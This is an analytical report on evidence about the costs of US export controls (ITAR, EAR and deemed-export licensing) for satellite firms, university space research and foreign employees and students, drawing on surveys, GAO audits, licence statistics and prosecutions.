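The worst delays affected the technical assistance agreements that cover talks with foreign customers. The average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 59 in 2004, 85 in 2005 and 106 in 2006. The State Department approved 90 per cent of the agreements submitted in 2006, but a supplier that cannot talk to a customer for three and a half months may miss the bid deadline and lose the sale.

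Large contracts took longer because State had to notify Congress. One prime contractor said this added at least two months and brought the usual wait to six months. A subcontractor said some foreign customers would not sign a contract until Congress had cleared the sale, but State could not notify Congress until there was a contract. Companies also had to give the Pentagon 45 days' notice to arrange a monitor for a meeting abroad, and one prime contractor put the extra cost of monitoring at more than $300,000, enough to lose an international programme.

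These accounts come from companies that wanted the rules changed, but they are more reliable than the loss estimates. A company knows when it applied for an agreement and when it received an answer, and the State Department could check both dates against its own files.

### What compliance cost, and for whom

Companies in the 2007 survey spent about $49 million a year complying with export controls. Salaries and outside lawyers made up 64 per cent of this and training 17 per cent. Spending rose by 37 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and the number of export control staff grew from about 150 to 220, while foreign sales grew by only 5 per cent.

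For the industry as a whole this was a small expense, about 1.5 per cent of foreign sales and one-twelfth of the reported lost sales, but it was a much greater burden for the smallest exporters. The table combines the Air Force Research Laboratory's cost figures with the sales in Landry's thesis.

| 2003–06 | Foreign sales | Compliance costs | Costs as a share of foreign sales | Costs as a share of all space sales |
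|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors | $10.6 billion | $113 million | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| Subcontractors | $2.6 billion | $58 million | 2.2% | 0.15% |
| Commodity suppliers | $0.4 billion | $28 million | 7.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the compliance cost is fixed, because a company needs someone who understands the rules whether it exports one part or a hundred. In 2006 prime contractors sold $16.6 million abroad for every employee working on export control, while commodity suppliers sold $1.3 million. The 7.4 per cent figure slightly overstates the difference, because many of the suppliers' parts go abroad inside satellites that a prime contractor has licensed, and sales of those parts count as domestic. But as a share of all space sales, the suppliers' costs were still more than four times as high as the prime contractors'.

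According to Landry's summary, a 2008 working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that the large contractors were healthy, largely because of government orders for new satellites, but worried about some key suppliers lower down the supply chain. It thought that uncertainty over licences had made companies less confident about competing abroad. It also argued that the controls had encouraged other countries to develop space technology and had failed to stop new space powers from emerging. The group said that the ITAR cost American companies up to $600 million a year and that the burden on commodity suppliers was nearly eight times that on prime contractors. These figures seem to come from the 2007 survey, which reported $588 million and a ratio of eight, so they do not independently confirm it.

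Small firms in general worried less about export controls than about domestic competition, labour costs, cuts to government space programmes, healthcare and taxes. They saw these as the main threats to their survival, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry ‘Deep Dive’ Assessment* (2014), a companion volume on the 2,325 companies in the second survey that described themselves as small. Nelson lists export controls among the problems that were more common for larger respondents. Larger organisations export more. Among those with annual sales above $1 billion, 47 per cent used the export system, compared with 18 per cent of those with sales below $10 million. Small firms often leave licensing to the bigger companies they supply. The heavy burden therefore falls on the minority of small firms that export on their own, and on those that would like to.

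### Avoiding exports altogether

In the 2007 survey, 16 per cent of companies said they had responded to the rules by deciding not to apply for licences in future, and between a quarter and a third had considered selling only to American customers. The second survey asked respondents which of eight harmful effects of export controls applied to them. Nelson gives the results for the 995 users of the export system.

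| Effect of export controls | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting items under the ITAR | 25.7% |
| Led foreign organisations to avoid American products or design them out | 22.5% |
| Led foreign organisations to offer "ITAR-free" products | 19.7% |
| Avoided exporting items under the EAR | 15.2% |
| Helped create competing foreign companies or product lines | 12.9% |
| Altered spending on space research and development | 10.1% |
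| Abandoned or altered space-related business lines | 8.3% |
| Moved production or research facilities abroad | 1.9% |

Most users of the export system reported none of these effects. Of the 514 respondents that chose at least one, 118 did not use the system, which leaves 396 of the 995 users, or 40 per cent. The table understates avoidance, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 336 respondents that had avoided ITAR exports, but the table's 25.7 per cent of 995 users is only 256. The other 80 had presumably avoided the export system so completely that they no longer counted as users.

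Respondents explained in their comments how this happened. One large company turned down a chance to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products because it found the rules hard to interpret, although the customer said the magnets were not controlled. If the customer was right, this was overcompliance, which means giving up lawful activity because the boundary is unclear or checking it costs too much. A small company said that understanding the ITAR would cost more than the sales were worth. Others feared penalties for an accidental violation, or never asked for a licence because they assumed the government would refuse. Some respondents did not know which rules they were avoiding: 27 of those who said they had avoided the EAR mentioned the ITAR in their explanation. The 15.2 per cent in the table therefore partly measures confusion between the two systems.

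Overcompliance also affected hiring. A prime contractor said in the 2007 survey that after several bad experiences "we do not hire foreign nationals". The law did not require this, since the company could have applied for licences. Another prime contractor said it rarely applied because, besides getting the licence, it had to write a control plan, alter its buildings and computer network, and have someone escort and monitor the employee.

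Other companies kept their foreign customers by having their products made abroad. One very large firm served all its customers outside the United States from a factory in France. Only 19 respondents had moved facilities abroad, probably because few could afford to. Licensing a design to a foreign manufacturer was cheaper. One very small company had trouble selling its thrusters abroad, which gave it a reason to share technology that the export rules were meant to keep in the United States. It was working with European and Japanese firms that would build their own thrusters from that technology.

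The comments are good evidence that these things happened, but they cannot show how often, because BIS chose which ones to print. The survey form also had no question about whether the controls had helped anyone, for instance by protecting an American supplier's secrets from a foreign rival.

### Research and innovation

The 100 respondents that altered their research spending gave two main reasons. Some saw little point in developing a product they could sell to few foreign customers. Others dropped a project once they realised the result might be controlled, as one large company did with a joint project with a British partner. Universities reported altering their research spending about three times as often as companies. These answers do not show whether the industry as a whole became less inventive.

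Landry, an Air Force major, studied that question in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The thesis focuses on subcontractors and commodity suppliers, which many earlier studies had called a major source of innovation. Landry conducted 17 interviews, seven with such firms and ten with government offices and other space organisations, and compared the answers with data from the 2007 survey. Landry measured innovation mainly by spending on research and development.

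Respondents said in nine of the interviews that the ITAR raised costs, in eight that it caused long delays, and in seven that it had little or no effect on innovation. Some companies did not think about the ITAR until they had already invented something and wanted to sell it abroad. The survey data were consistent with the interviews, as research spending rose by an average of 8 per cent a year between 2003 and 2006. Landry concluded that there was "no significant evidence" that the ITAR directly affected innovation, but that it might do some indirect harm, for example by strengthening foreign competitors.

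This is weak evidence that the ITAR did no harm. The data begin four years after the 1999 transfer, so they cannot show whether research would have grown faster without it. They also measure spending, which may not reflect how much companies invented. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that American makers had introduced no new satellite bus, the basic model that a maker adapts for each customer, since the Boeing 702 in 1999, while European makers had introduced three in the previous five years. But European governments had invested directly in their companies' commercial satellites, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of export controls either.

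The thesis does report one possible sign of decline. Commodity suppliers' self-funded research spending fell from 24 per cent of space sales in 2003 to 19 per cent in 2006. But their sales rose by 27 per cent over the same period, so this spending stayed at about $360 million a year.

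## Reports from university space researchers

Universities sell few satellites, so sales figures are a poor measure of how export controls affected them. Soon after the 1999 transfer, space researchers began to complain that they were losing foreign students, partners and launches, and many of their accounts are specific enough to believe. But nobody appears to have measured whether American universities published less space science, trained fewer foreign students or joined fewer missions after 1999. Most of the evidence is testimony from people who wanted looser rules. The rest is a count of restrictive contract clauses and some answers in two surveys.

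### Why publishable research needed a licence

The scandal behind the 1999 law concerned commercial satellites, but the State Department's new rules also named experimental, scientific and research satellites. The rules covered payloads too, including any instrument a university built to fly on a satellite. Researchers expected the fundamental research exclusion to protect them because they intended to publish their results. *Summary of ITAR Dilemma* (2001), a handout from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, explains why the exclusion often didn't protect them.

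At least one federal agency had reasoned that the exclusion covered only written results. In its view, an instrument was hardware, not a result, and belonged on the munitions list because it would fly on a satellite. COGR replied that NSDD-189, the presidential directive behind the exclusion, protects the conduct of research as well as its results. The directive does mention conduct, but it makes an exception for statutory restrictions, and Congress had made the 1999 transfer by statute. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) reports that the narrower reading still held years later.

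University researchers had trouble sharing information that came from outside the university. To fit an instrument onto a satellite, researchers need to know where the bolt holes go, which connectors to use and how large the instrument can be. The satellite's manufacturer supplies these details, so they are not results of the university's research. Contractors and funding agencies insisted on a licence before a foreign student or collaborator could see these details.

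COGR's *Export Controls and Universities* (2004) noted that the exclusion also did not cover shipping equipment abroad or training foreigners to use it. A team could therefore publish a complete description of its instrument and still need permission to send it to a European laboratory or show the staff there how to operate it.

### Cases from the first two years

The most concrete complaints are in COGR's *Examples of University Problems* (2001). A Chinese postdoctoral researcher had written software for Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite for testing general relativity. NASA reviewed the software, stamped it "ITAR-controlled" and required the researcher to get a licence before reading NASA's comments on it. A defence contractor told another university that a Canadian had to stop working on devices for growing cells on the International Space Station, although the university's contract did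 not restrict foreign staff. On a third project, a European university fell behind in building an instrument for a NASA mission. Each month of delay would have cost NASA $1 million, but the project officer hesitated to let an American scientist go and help.

Universities also lost money and launches. One passed up about $3 million from the Egyptian government, which wanted to use satellites to study the phases of the moon and determine the dates of Muslim holy days. A doctoral student built a small satellite from parts sold at an electronics shop, and its design was on the web. A space centre in Moscow offered to launch it free, but the ITAR did not seem to allow that, and a private launch would have cost $500,000 to $2 million.

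COGR wanted the rules changed, chose the cases itself and didn't name the universities, so its list cannot show how common these problems were. It does not report that the State Department refused a licence in any of the cases. The Egyptian project ended because the university was worried about the ITAR, and COGR complained that NASA and State Department officials seemed unaware of the exclusion. Some of the damage therefore came from confusion about the rules.

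*The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* (Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues, 2012) describes the case of Thomas Zurbuchen, a Swiss citizen at the University of Michigan. He was leading work on a plasma instrument for MESSENGER, NASA's probe to Mercury, when the 1999 transfer cut him off from the project. He returned once he had a green card. His laboratory later admitted only Americans and kept its doors and computers locked.

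### State's exemption of 2002

The State Department responded to the universities in 2002 with an exemption for space research. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009), the charter for a hearing, lists the exemption's main conditions. Only an accredited American university could use it, and only for articles made solely for fundamental research. The recipient had to be a university, a government research centre or an established private centre with government funding, in a NATO country or a designated non-NATO ally. The university also had to publish everything about the article, including its design, and everything learned from using it.

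According to Finarelli and Alexander's (2008) summary of a National Research Council workshop on the ITAR and space science, the amendments also let universities work with some foreign nationals inside the United States without a licence. But the exemption still depended on nationality, and it would not have helped the student with the offer from Moscow because Russia was neither in NATO nor a designated ally.

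Limiting the exemption to universities was a bigger obstacle than it may appear, because universities rarely fly a mission alone. Companies build the spacecraft, and federal laboratories often manage the project. Those partners still needed licences or technical assistance agreements to work with foreigners or even discuss mission plans with them, so most of the conversations in an exempt university's project could fall outside the exemption.

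Researchers also disagreed about whether the publication condition required results to be in print already or only an intention to publish. Promising to publish the whole design was risky if part of it depended on a contractor's confidential data. It was also unclear what a professor could tell foreign students in class. Finarelli and Alexander wrote that violations could be crimes, so universities interpreted the rules cautiously and often accepted burdens "that might not be necessary".

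### The workshop on space science

NASA's head of science, Mary Cleave, asked for the workshop in November 2006, and more than 60 people attended it in Washington the following September. They included space scientists, university export officers, contractors, congressional staff and officials from State, Commerce and NASA. They worked through case studies on research inside the United States, dealings with foreigners abroad and licensing. One aim was to find out how much of the trouble came from the regulations and how much from misunderstanding them.

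The workshop is more useful than a list of complaints from one side because regulators could answer the researchers directly. But Finarelli and Alexander say that their summary does not represent a consensus, and a discussion of selected cases cannot show how many projects suffered.

Later writers relied on the workshop more heavily than its evidence justifies. The House Committee on Science and Technology used it for its account of academic space research, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* cited it as evidence that the controls were harming science. *Tilting at windmills* (Burris, 2010), a law thesis that set out to test the reformers' claims, lists it among the sources for the critics' case. All three repeat the same testimony. Frederick Tarantino, president of the Universities Space Research Association, also cited the workshop in a letter to Space News,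 *ITAR Harms Science*, and added that the association's 102 member universities had voted unanimously for a resolution calling for reform. The vote shows how widely universities shared the complaint, but it does not measure how much research they had lost.

### Restrictive clauses in research contracts

A university can lose the fundamental research exclusion because of contract clauses that limit publication or foreign staff, so the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR asked 20 universities to report any such clauses they received between August 2003 and February 2004. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* analyses 138 of the 180 reports. It leaves out classified contracts, work other than research, and projects that companies or foundations funded with their own money.

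| Type of clause | Accepted as written | Accepted after changes | Award refused | Still in negotiation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's standard disclosure clause | 18 | 19 | 3 | 7 | 47 |
| Other limits on publication | 11 | 27 | 6 | 7 | 51 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 9 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 33 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 15 | 23 | 138 |

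The standard disclosure clause barred a university from releasing any unclassified information about a project without the contracting officer's approval, which it had to request at least 45 days in advance. In a case study on remote sensing, the task force explained that accepting this clause would have put the work under the ITAR's satellite category, so foreign researchers could not have taken part without a State Department licence. Some universities persuaded the sponsor to drop the clause and accept 30 days to review and comment on a draft instead.

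Universities refused few awards, but negotiations were slow. Of the 74 cases with a recorded time, 22 took more than three months. One university spent seven months reaching agreement on the publication terms of a multimillion-dollar subcontract. The Defense Department then insisted that no foreign nationals work on it, and the task force expected the university to refuse the money.

Companies were responsible for some of the restrictions. Industrial contractors passed one Air Force clause on foreign nationals down to universities 13 times, although no federal agency put it into a contract signed directly with a university. The task force asked agencies to tell contractors that they did not have to pass such clauses on when a university was doing basic research.

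The task force's count of 138 clauses is the best count of restrictions on campus, but it offers little evidence about the satellite transfer. The Defense Department was the source of 96 of the clauses, directly or through companies, and NASA was the source of only one. The standard disclosure clause dates from 1991, before the transfer. The task force left out the federally funded research centres that universities run, which do much of the country's space science. It had no baseline, because nobody had kept comparable records in earlier years. Its members had the impression that restrictions had become more common since early 2001, two years after the transfer.

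AAU and COGR repeated their survey in 2007–08. The House committee quotes their finding that agencies were using more kinds of restriction and had begun to put them into grants as well as contracts. In the first survey, nearly all the clauses were in contracts. This is some evidence of a trend, though again for research in general and not for space science.

### How much money universities turned down

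Dwyer and colleagues report figures from David Broniatowski and colleagues on research funding that universities refused. MIT had turned down more than $3 million in research contracts over two years because of clauses on publication or nationality, and the University of California at Berkeley had rejected $500,000 from the Army Corps of Engineers. Each university spent well over $400 million a year on research, so the refusals came to less than 1 per cent of the total, and about 0.4 per cent at MIT.

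Dwyer and colleagues, who were at MIT, thought this share misleading. Most of the refused contracts were in engineering or computer science, so a department such as aerospace engineering lost a larger part of its budget. The figures also omit contracts for which researchers never applied. Both points are reasonable, but Dwyer and colleagues didn't quantify either. On the other hand, not all of the money was for space research. *U.S. Seeks to Control Research*, in the bulletin of the Canadian Association of University Teachers, explains that Berkeley refused the Army's money after the Corps asked for the names of all foreign nationals on the project. Neither account connects that project to satellites.

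Research that one university refused may also have been done at another. Michigan had laboratories open only to US citizens, so it could accept restricted work that MIT and the University of Maryland would not do on campus. The controls brought universities with such laboratories some business as well as burdens, and Dwyer and colleagues point out that these universities could lose contracts if looser rules let others compete.

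Broniatowski's group also tried to describe the controls' effects on national security in *Balancing the Needs for Space Research and National Security in the ITAR* (2005). The paper contrasts the ITAR's precautionary approach, which restricts space technology in case it proves dangerous, with the view of many academics that the government should first demonstrate a risk. It offers a "notional model" of how controls might protect security in the short term and weaken it later by slowing innovation. The model is a set of hypotheses about harm, not a measurement of it. The group used interviews and analyses to support the model and proposed more interviews to refine it.

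### Lectures and foreign students

Dwyer and colleagues report that aerospace professors cut material from their lectures for fear of revealing controlled information to foreign students, and limited what they discussed with those students outside class. They do not say how many professors did this or what students missed. Some of the cuts were probably unnecessary, since the ITAR do not control general scientific and engineering principles that universities commonly teach. A detailed lesson on a particular spacecraft component would have been harder to defend as general principles.

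They also write that American aerospace programmes have far fewer foreign students than other fields, and attribute this to the ITAR. Some students could not join projects, and others realised they would struggle to find an aerospace job afterwards. But this compares fields at only one point in time. Aerospace may also have had fewer foreign students before 1999, because defence companies have long preferred citizens.

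A better test would compare foreign enrolment in aerospace with enrolment in a field such as mechanical engineering for several years before and after 1999. Similar comparisons could cover joint missions and papers with foreign co-authors. Even then, a fall in aerospace enrolment after 2001 could have come from export controls, visa policy or both, because the government tightened visa rules after the attacks of September 2001 and gave extra scrutiny to applicants in certain research fields.

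### Universities in the 2014 survey

Commerce's survey of the space industry is less open to selection by advocates because it was compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 46 universities among the 995 users of the export control system. About 13 of the universities (28 per cent) said that export controls had led them to alter their research spending, compared with 9 per cent of companies. About 11 (24 per cent), possibly including some of the same universities, had avoided space products or services under the EAR, compared with 15 per cent of companies.

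Only eight of the 46 universities manufactured anything on the survey's product list. The Bureau suggested that the others encountered export controls mainly through their foreign students and professors, which would explain why the effect appeared in research rather than sales. Many universities commented that they had given up projects because of limits on working with foreign universities or staff. One reported that it could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners abroad did not want to deal with the ITAR. Another said it had "found it more difficult to participate in space research" since the transfer to State.

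That last answer is a comparison with the years before 1999, but it is one university's recollection more than ten years later. The percentages are not compared with those years, and they come from few universities. The word "altered" also leaves unclear whether spending rose or fell, or by how much.

### After satellites returned to Commerce

After the 2014 reform, universities could compare the old and new systems from recent experience. *Export Control Revisions and CubeSat Programs* (2015) reports an informal survey of 12 organisations, eight of them universities, that worked with or were interested in CubeSats, small standardised satellites that students often build. One respondent had become "a lot more comfortable" bringing foreign students into the laboratory. Several found Commerce's licences easier to handle than State's technical assistance agreements. The new rules also included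 an exception for spacecraft that universities export for fundamental research.

Others had changed little, and some universities still kept foreign students away from hardware and software. One respondent had avoided foreigners from the start and planned to continue, but admitted that American students could have benefited from working with them. Another doubted that the rules had ever slowed the growth of CubeSats as a whole, because many universities had learned to work within them and the rest "assumed that they were exempt".

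The survey had too few respondents to show how much the reform helped, but it suggests that some universities' caution outlasted the rules that caused it. Student projects also still cause confusion. AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, complains in a position paper that universities and regulators still spend time working out whether the ITAR cover a student's rocket or CubeSat. It wants the government to treat such projects as fundamental research from the start, as long as a university supervises them and the students intend to publish.

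## Deemed exports in audits, licence records and prosecutions

University researchers complained that export rules kept foreign students off projects, but nobody counted how many students were excluded. The deemed-export rule does leave official records, because an employer that wants to share controlled technology with a foreign employee must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS handles roughly 900 to 1,500 such applications a year. By comparison, the Institute of International Education counted about 950,000 foreign students in the United States in 2021–22, and that figure excludes foreign scientists and engineers who worked for companies.

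### Applications, nationalities and waiting times

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World* gives the outcome of every application from 2016 to 2020. A table in the bureau's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* gives the totals for 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,476 | 1,377 (93%) | 13 | 86 |
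| 2017 | 1,525 | 1,394 (91%) | 24 | 107 |
| 2018 | 985 | 824 (84%) | 11 | 150 |
| 2019 | 1,309 | 1,113 (85%) | 3 | 193 |
| 2020 | 1,216 | 1,068 (88%) | 6 | 142 |
| 2021 | 924 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,457 | – | – | – |

BIS denied 57 of the 6,511 applications in the first five years, less than 1 per cent. It returned another 10 per cent, which it does when an application is incomplete or the employer didn't need a licence. Deemed exports made up only 3 per cent of the licence applications BIS handled in 2020.

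A few nationalities account for most deemed-export licences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), BIS denied three of 482 applications to release technology to Chinese citizens in 2020. Those 482 were about 40 per cent of that year's applications. In 2021 BIS approved 281 licences for Chinese citizens, 182 for Iranians and 99 for Indians. In 2022 it approved all six applications for Taiwanese citizens.

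The high approval rate does not show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve almost anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies rarely pay for an application they expect to fail. BIS (2023) made much the same point to Congress about licences for Chinese firms on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence even for many ordinary goods. Both were discussing exports abroad, but the argument is probably stronger for hiring, because an employer that expects a refusal can choose another candidate.

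One licence can name several employees, and an employee can need more than one licence, so the number of licences is not the same as the number of people they cover.

The best comparison of deemed-export licences with the foreign workforce is old. *Export Controls* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at citizens of 13 "countries of concern". Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, immigration officials approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, for them in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences. Over the same period, Commerce licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from those countries, or about three for every thousand visas.

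GAO acknowledged that many H-1B workers do not need a licence. The visa figure also probably counts people again when they renew, because it exceeds 200,000 in 2007, when the law allowed companies only 85,000 new H-1B workers a year. But it leaves out foreign students and exchange visitors, who do much of the work in university laboratories.

Waiting times are harder to establish because the published averages combine all kinds of licence. The average was 39 days in fiscal year 2002 and 38 days in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications.

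Exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 56 per cent of respondents said their applications took more than 180 days on average. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. But the official average is also flawed, because it excludes applications that BIS has not finished processing, however long they have been pending. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. In the council's August 2026 survey, seven of the 20 firms that answered the question (35 per cent) cited delays to deemed-export licences.

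### Two decades of audits

Auditors have mostly worried that too few employers apply for deemed-export licences. In a follow-up to an earlier review, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2001) noted that only two federal agencies applied in 1999, for five licences in total. Federal agencies run some of the largest laboratories in the country, and the inspector general recommended that Commerce explain the rule to them and to industry.

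GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined how Commerce identified people who needed licences and what it did after granting licences. In fiscal year 2001 Commerce approved 822 applications and rejected three. Most of the licences let people from countries of concern work with advanced computers, electronics, or telecommunications and information security. Commerce attached security conditions to nearly all of them, such as limits on what the employee could see, but its staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. Commerce screened tens of thousands of visa applications from people abroad, but not people already in the country who were changing to a work visa, such as foreign students taking a first job after graduating.

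The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) and found gaps in both the rule and its enforcement. People from countries of concern could avoid the rule by first becoming citizens or permanent residents of another country. The office also thought the definition of "use" technology let foreigners work with too much controlled equipment.

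In GAO's December 2006 report on universities, university officials said that their institutions did almost entirely fundamental research, so export controls seldom affected them. GAO did not show that they were wrong, but it criticized State and Commerce for not using available data on research and foreign participation to identify where universities might be vulnerable. It recommended that both agencies do this and improve their guidance.

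By the time of the 2011 review, Commerce had made little progress on the older recommendations. It had started a programme to monitor licence conditions in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. It had also cut its screening of overseas visa applications from about 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009. Commerce said that following up leads produced better investigations than searching a huge database, but it gave GAO no documents to support this. The 54,000 applications had yielded only about 160 cases for field offices to look into, and GAO did not report how many of those turned out to be violations.

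GAO was particularly concerned about small and medium-sized companies, which often hired foreigners without knowing about the rule. Commerce and company representatives said the growing biotechnology sector would benefit from more outreach. Employment in American biotechnology research had doubled from about 75,000 in 2003 to about 150,000 in 2006, and US counterintelligence officials had listed the field among those of particular interest to foreign collectors.

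In its fourth review, in 2020, GAO returned to universities and examined the export compliance programmes of nine. The programmes generally matched the government's guidelines but had gaps in areas such as risk assessment, training and internal audits. University officials said the guidance from State and Commerce suited companies better than universities and left questions about fundamental research unanswered. GAO recommended better guidance, as it had in 2006.

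None of these audits measured how much controlled technology reached foreign governments through people working in the United States. The 2011 review came closest, citing intelligence reports that foreign scientists, engineers and businesspeople had gained unauthorized access to dual-use technology, but GAO named the countries responsible only in a classified version. There is therefore good public evidence about whether Commerce followed its own procedures, but not about what happened when it didn't.

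### The proposal to widen the rule

In March 2005, BIS asked for comments on two changes suggested by the inspector general. The first would have judged people by country of birth as well as current nationality. The second would have changed "and" to "or" in the definition of "use" technology, which lists six elements from operation to refurbishing, so that information for any one element, rather than all six, would count.

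The one-word change would have affected laboratories more than the birthplace test. Instructions for simply operating a listed fermenter would have become controlled technology, even if the laboratory planned to publish all its research results. A university would have had to find every listed instrument on campus, determine which countries' citizens needed a licence to learn to operate it, and track who used it.

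BIS received more than 300 comments on the proposal, and universities strongly opposed it. They argued that the inventory would be expensive and would do little for security, since foreigners could buy many of the same instruments abroad. They also objected that the birthplace test would treat people as security risks because of countries they had left as children. Universities would have had to pay for the change, so their cost estimates deserve some caution, but the basic point about equipment follows from the proposed wording.

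BIS withdrew both ideas in May 2006 and confirmed that all six elements were necessary. Even its own staff seem to have found the six-element test difficult to apply. According to GAO's 2011 review, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed Commerce's guidance on "use" technology and applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce processed them over 17 months and then told NIH it no longer needed to apply, although the definition had not changed. If a federal health agency in direct contact with Commerce could not tell whether it needed licences, a small company would probably struggle too.

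Instead of widening the rule, Commerce appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee of members from industry, universities and national security, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that Commerce should replace it. It wanted Commerce to control fewer technologies but guard them more closely, and to have a panel of outside scientists remove outdated entries from the list every year. Organisations with good internal controls would qualify as "trusted" and face less paperwork. The committee did agree with the inspector general that a person's latest passport was too crude a test, and wanted officials to also consider birthplace, past residence and other ties.

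Commerce adopted only some of these recommendations. It set up a standing committee on emerging technology and research in 2008 and asked for public comments on the others. That October BIS proposed an exception that would have let vetted companies share technology with their own foreign employees and subsidiaries without individual licences, but it never finished the rule. It did not adopt the broader test of a person's ties either.

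The 2016 revision of the regulations settled the nationality question the other way, writing into the text BIS's existing practice of considering only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It also tightened the definition of a release and provided that sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the file stays encrypted from end to end and meets certain other conditions. It kept the six-part definition of "use". The rule therefore covered slightly less than it had twelve years earlier, when the inspector general recommended widening it.

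### Roth, Lowell and Butler

Penalties for deemed exports are rare. GAO found that 16 Commerce investigations ended in penalties between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, nine of which involved citizens of a single country. Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, and the largest fine was $560,000. Three of the cases were criminal, and in these Commerce also barred a company and two people from exporting for 20 years each.

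Universities hear more often about three academic cases, but none of them was a deemed export under Commerce's rules.

The closest case is that of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked with a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma devices on their wings. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project and took some of its documents to China in 2006. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles or services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

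Sharing data with the students was the same kind of domestic release that the deemed-export rule covers. But the data came from a military project, so the ITAR applied and prosecutors relied on the Arms Export Control Act. Roth argued that he did not know the work was on the munitions list. The appeals court held in 2011 that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. There was evidence that he knew, because the university's export control officer had warned him. His conviction is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a professor who misclassifies civilian technology by mistake.

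In 2013 BIS imposed a $100,000 penalty on the University of Massachusetts Lowell for shipping atmospheric-sensing equipment to Pakistan's space agency in 2007. BIS suspended the whole amount for a two-year probation, and the university paid nothing. The equipment was EAR99 and needed a licence only because the space agency was on the Entity List. Checking the customer's name against that public list would have prevented the violation.

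Thomas Butler's case is the most relevant to biology and the easiest to misread. Butler, an infectious disease specialist at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 counts. A jury convicted him of 47, and he received a two-year sentence.

Of those 47 counts, 44 concerned money, mainly payments from drug companies for clinical trials that prosecutors said he had hidden from the university. The other three concerned one parcel of plague samples that he sent to Tanzania by Federal Express in September 2002. They covered the missing Commerce licence and the way he had described and shipped the package. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the missing vials. Few of the convictions involved export law, and none involved the deemed-export rule, because nobody accused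 him of revealing controlled technology to a foreigner. His intention to do open research would not have exempted the parcel, because the fundamental research exclusion does not cover physical samples.

For universities, these cases are therefore more a warning about shipping and military contracts than about foreign students in ordinary laboratories. Prosecutors may miss most violations of the deemed-export rule, though, because conversations leave less evidence than shipments.

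### Why there are so few licences

The simplest explanation is that few people need a deemed-export licence. Most technology in American workplaces is either EAR99 or can be shared with citizens of most countries without a licence, and operating a listed machine rarely involves all six elements of "use". At universities, the fundamental research exclusion covers most of what remains. If this explanation is complete, the burden is light, although universities and companies still spend money finding out that they don't need a licence.

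GAO leaned towards the explanation that employers do not apply because they have never heard of the rule, which it thought was common among smaller companies. A third possibility is overcompliance, where employers know about the rule but keep foreigners away from the technology instead of applying. One satellite contractor told the government in 2007 that it had stopped hiring foreign nationals. Some employers also exclude people who do not need a licence. In 2019 Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had misread the ITAR and EAR and advertised jobs only to citizens or, in some cases, citizens and permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under either set of rules, so the company could have hired them without a licence.

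All of these explanations are compatible with GAO's figures. If 0.3 per cent of the 1.05 million visa approvals involved technology that needed a licence, employers had obtained almost every licence they should have. If the share was 1 per cent, about 10,500 approvals needed licences and employers had obtained fewer than a third of them. Nobody has estimated the share, so the comparison between visas and licences cannot be used to tell whether compliance was nearly perfect or poor.

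Investigators could audit a random sample of several hundred foreign employees and students, finding out what technology each had seen and whether it needed a licence. GAO recommended something similar in 2011, when it asked Commerce to assess how many H-1B workers should have been covered, and Commerce agreed. Since February 2011, the visa petition has also required employers to certify whether the worker will need an export licence. Matching those certifications to BIS's files would show how many employers said they needed a licence but never got one. It would not catch employers that wrongly said they didn't need one, so the random audit would still be necessary.

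Overcompliance is harder to find because it leaves no licence application on record. Auditors would have to include projects with no foreign staff and ask managers whether they had turned anyone away and why. Job advertisements are easier to check, since many state that applicants must be US citizens or "US persons". BIS could also publish its reasons for returning applications. If most of the 142 it returned in 2020 needed no licence, confusion about the rule led to more than one in twenty of that year's applications.

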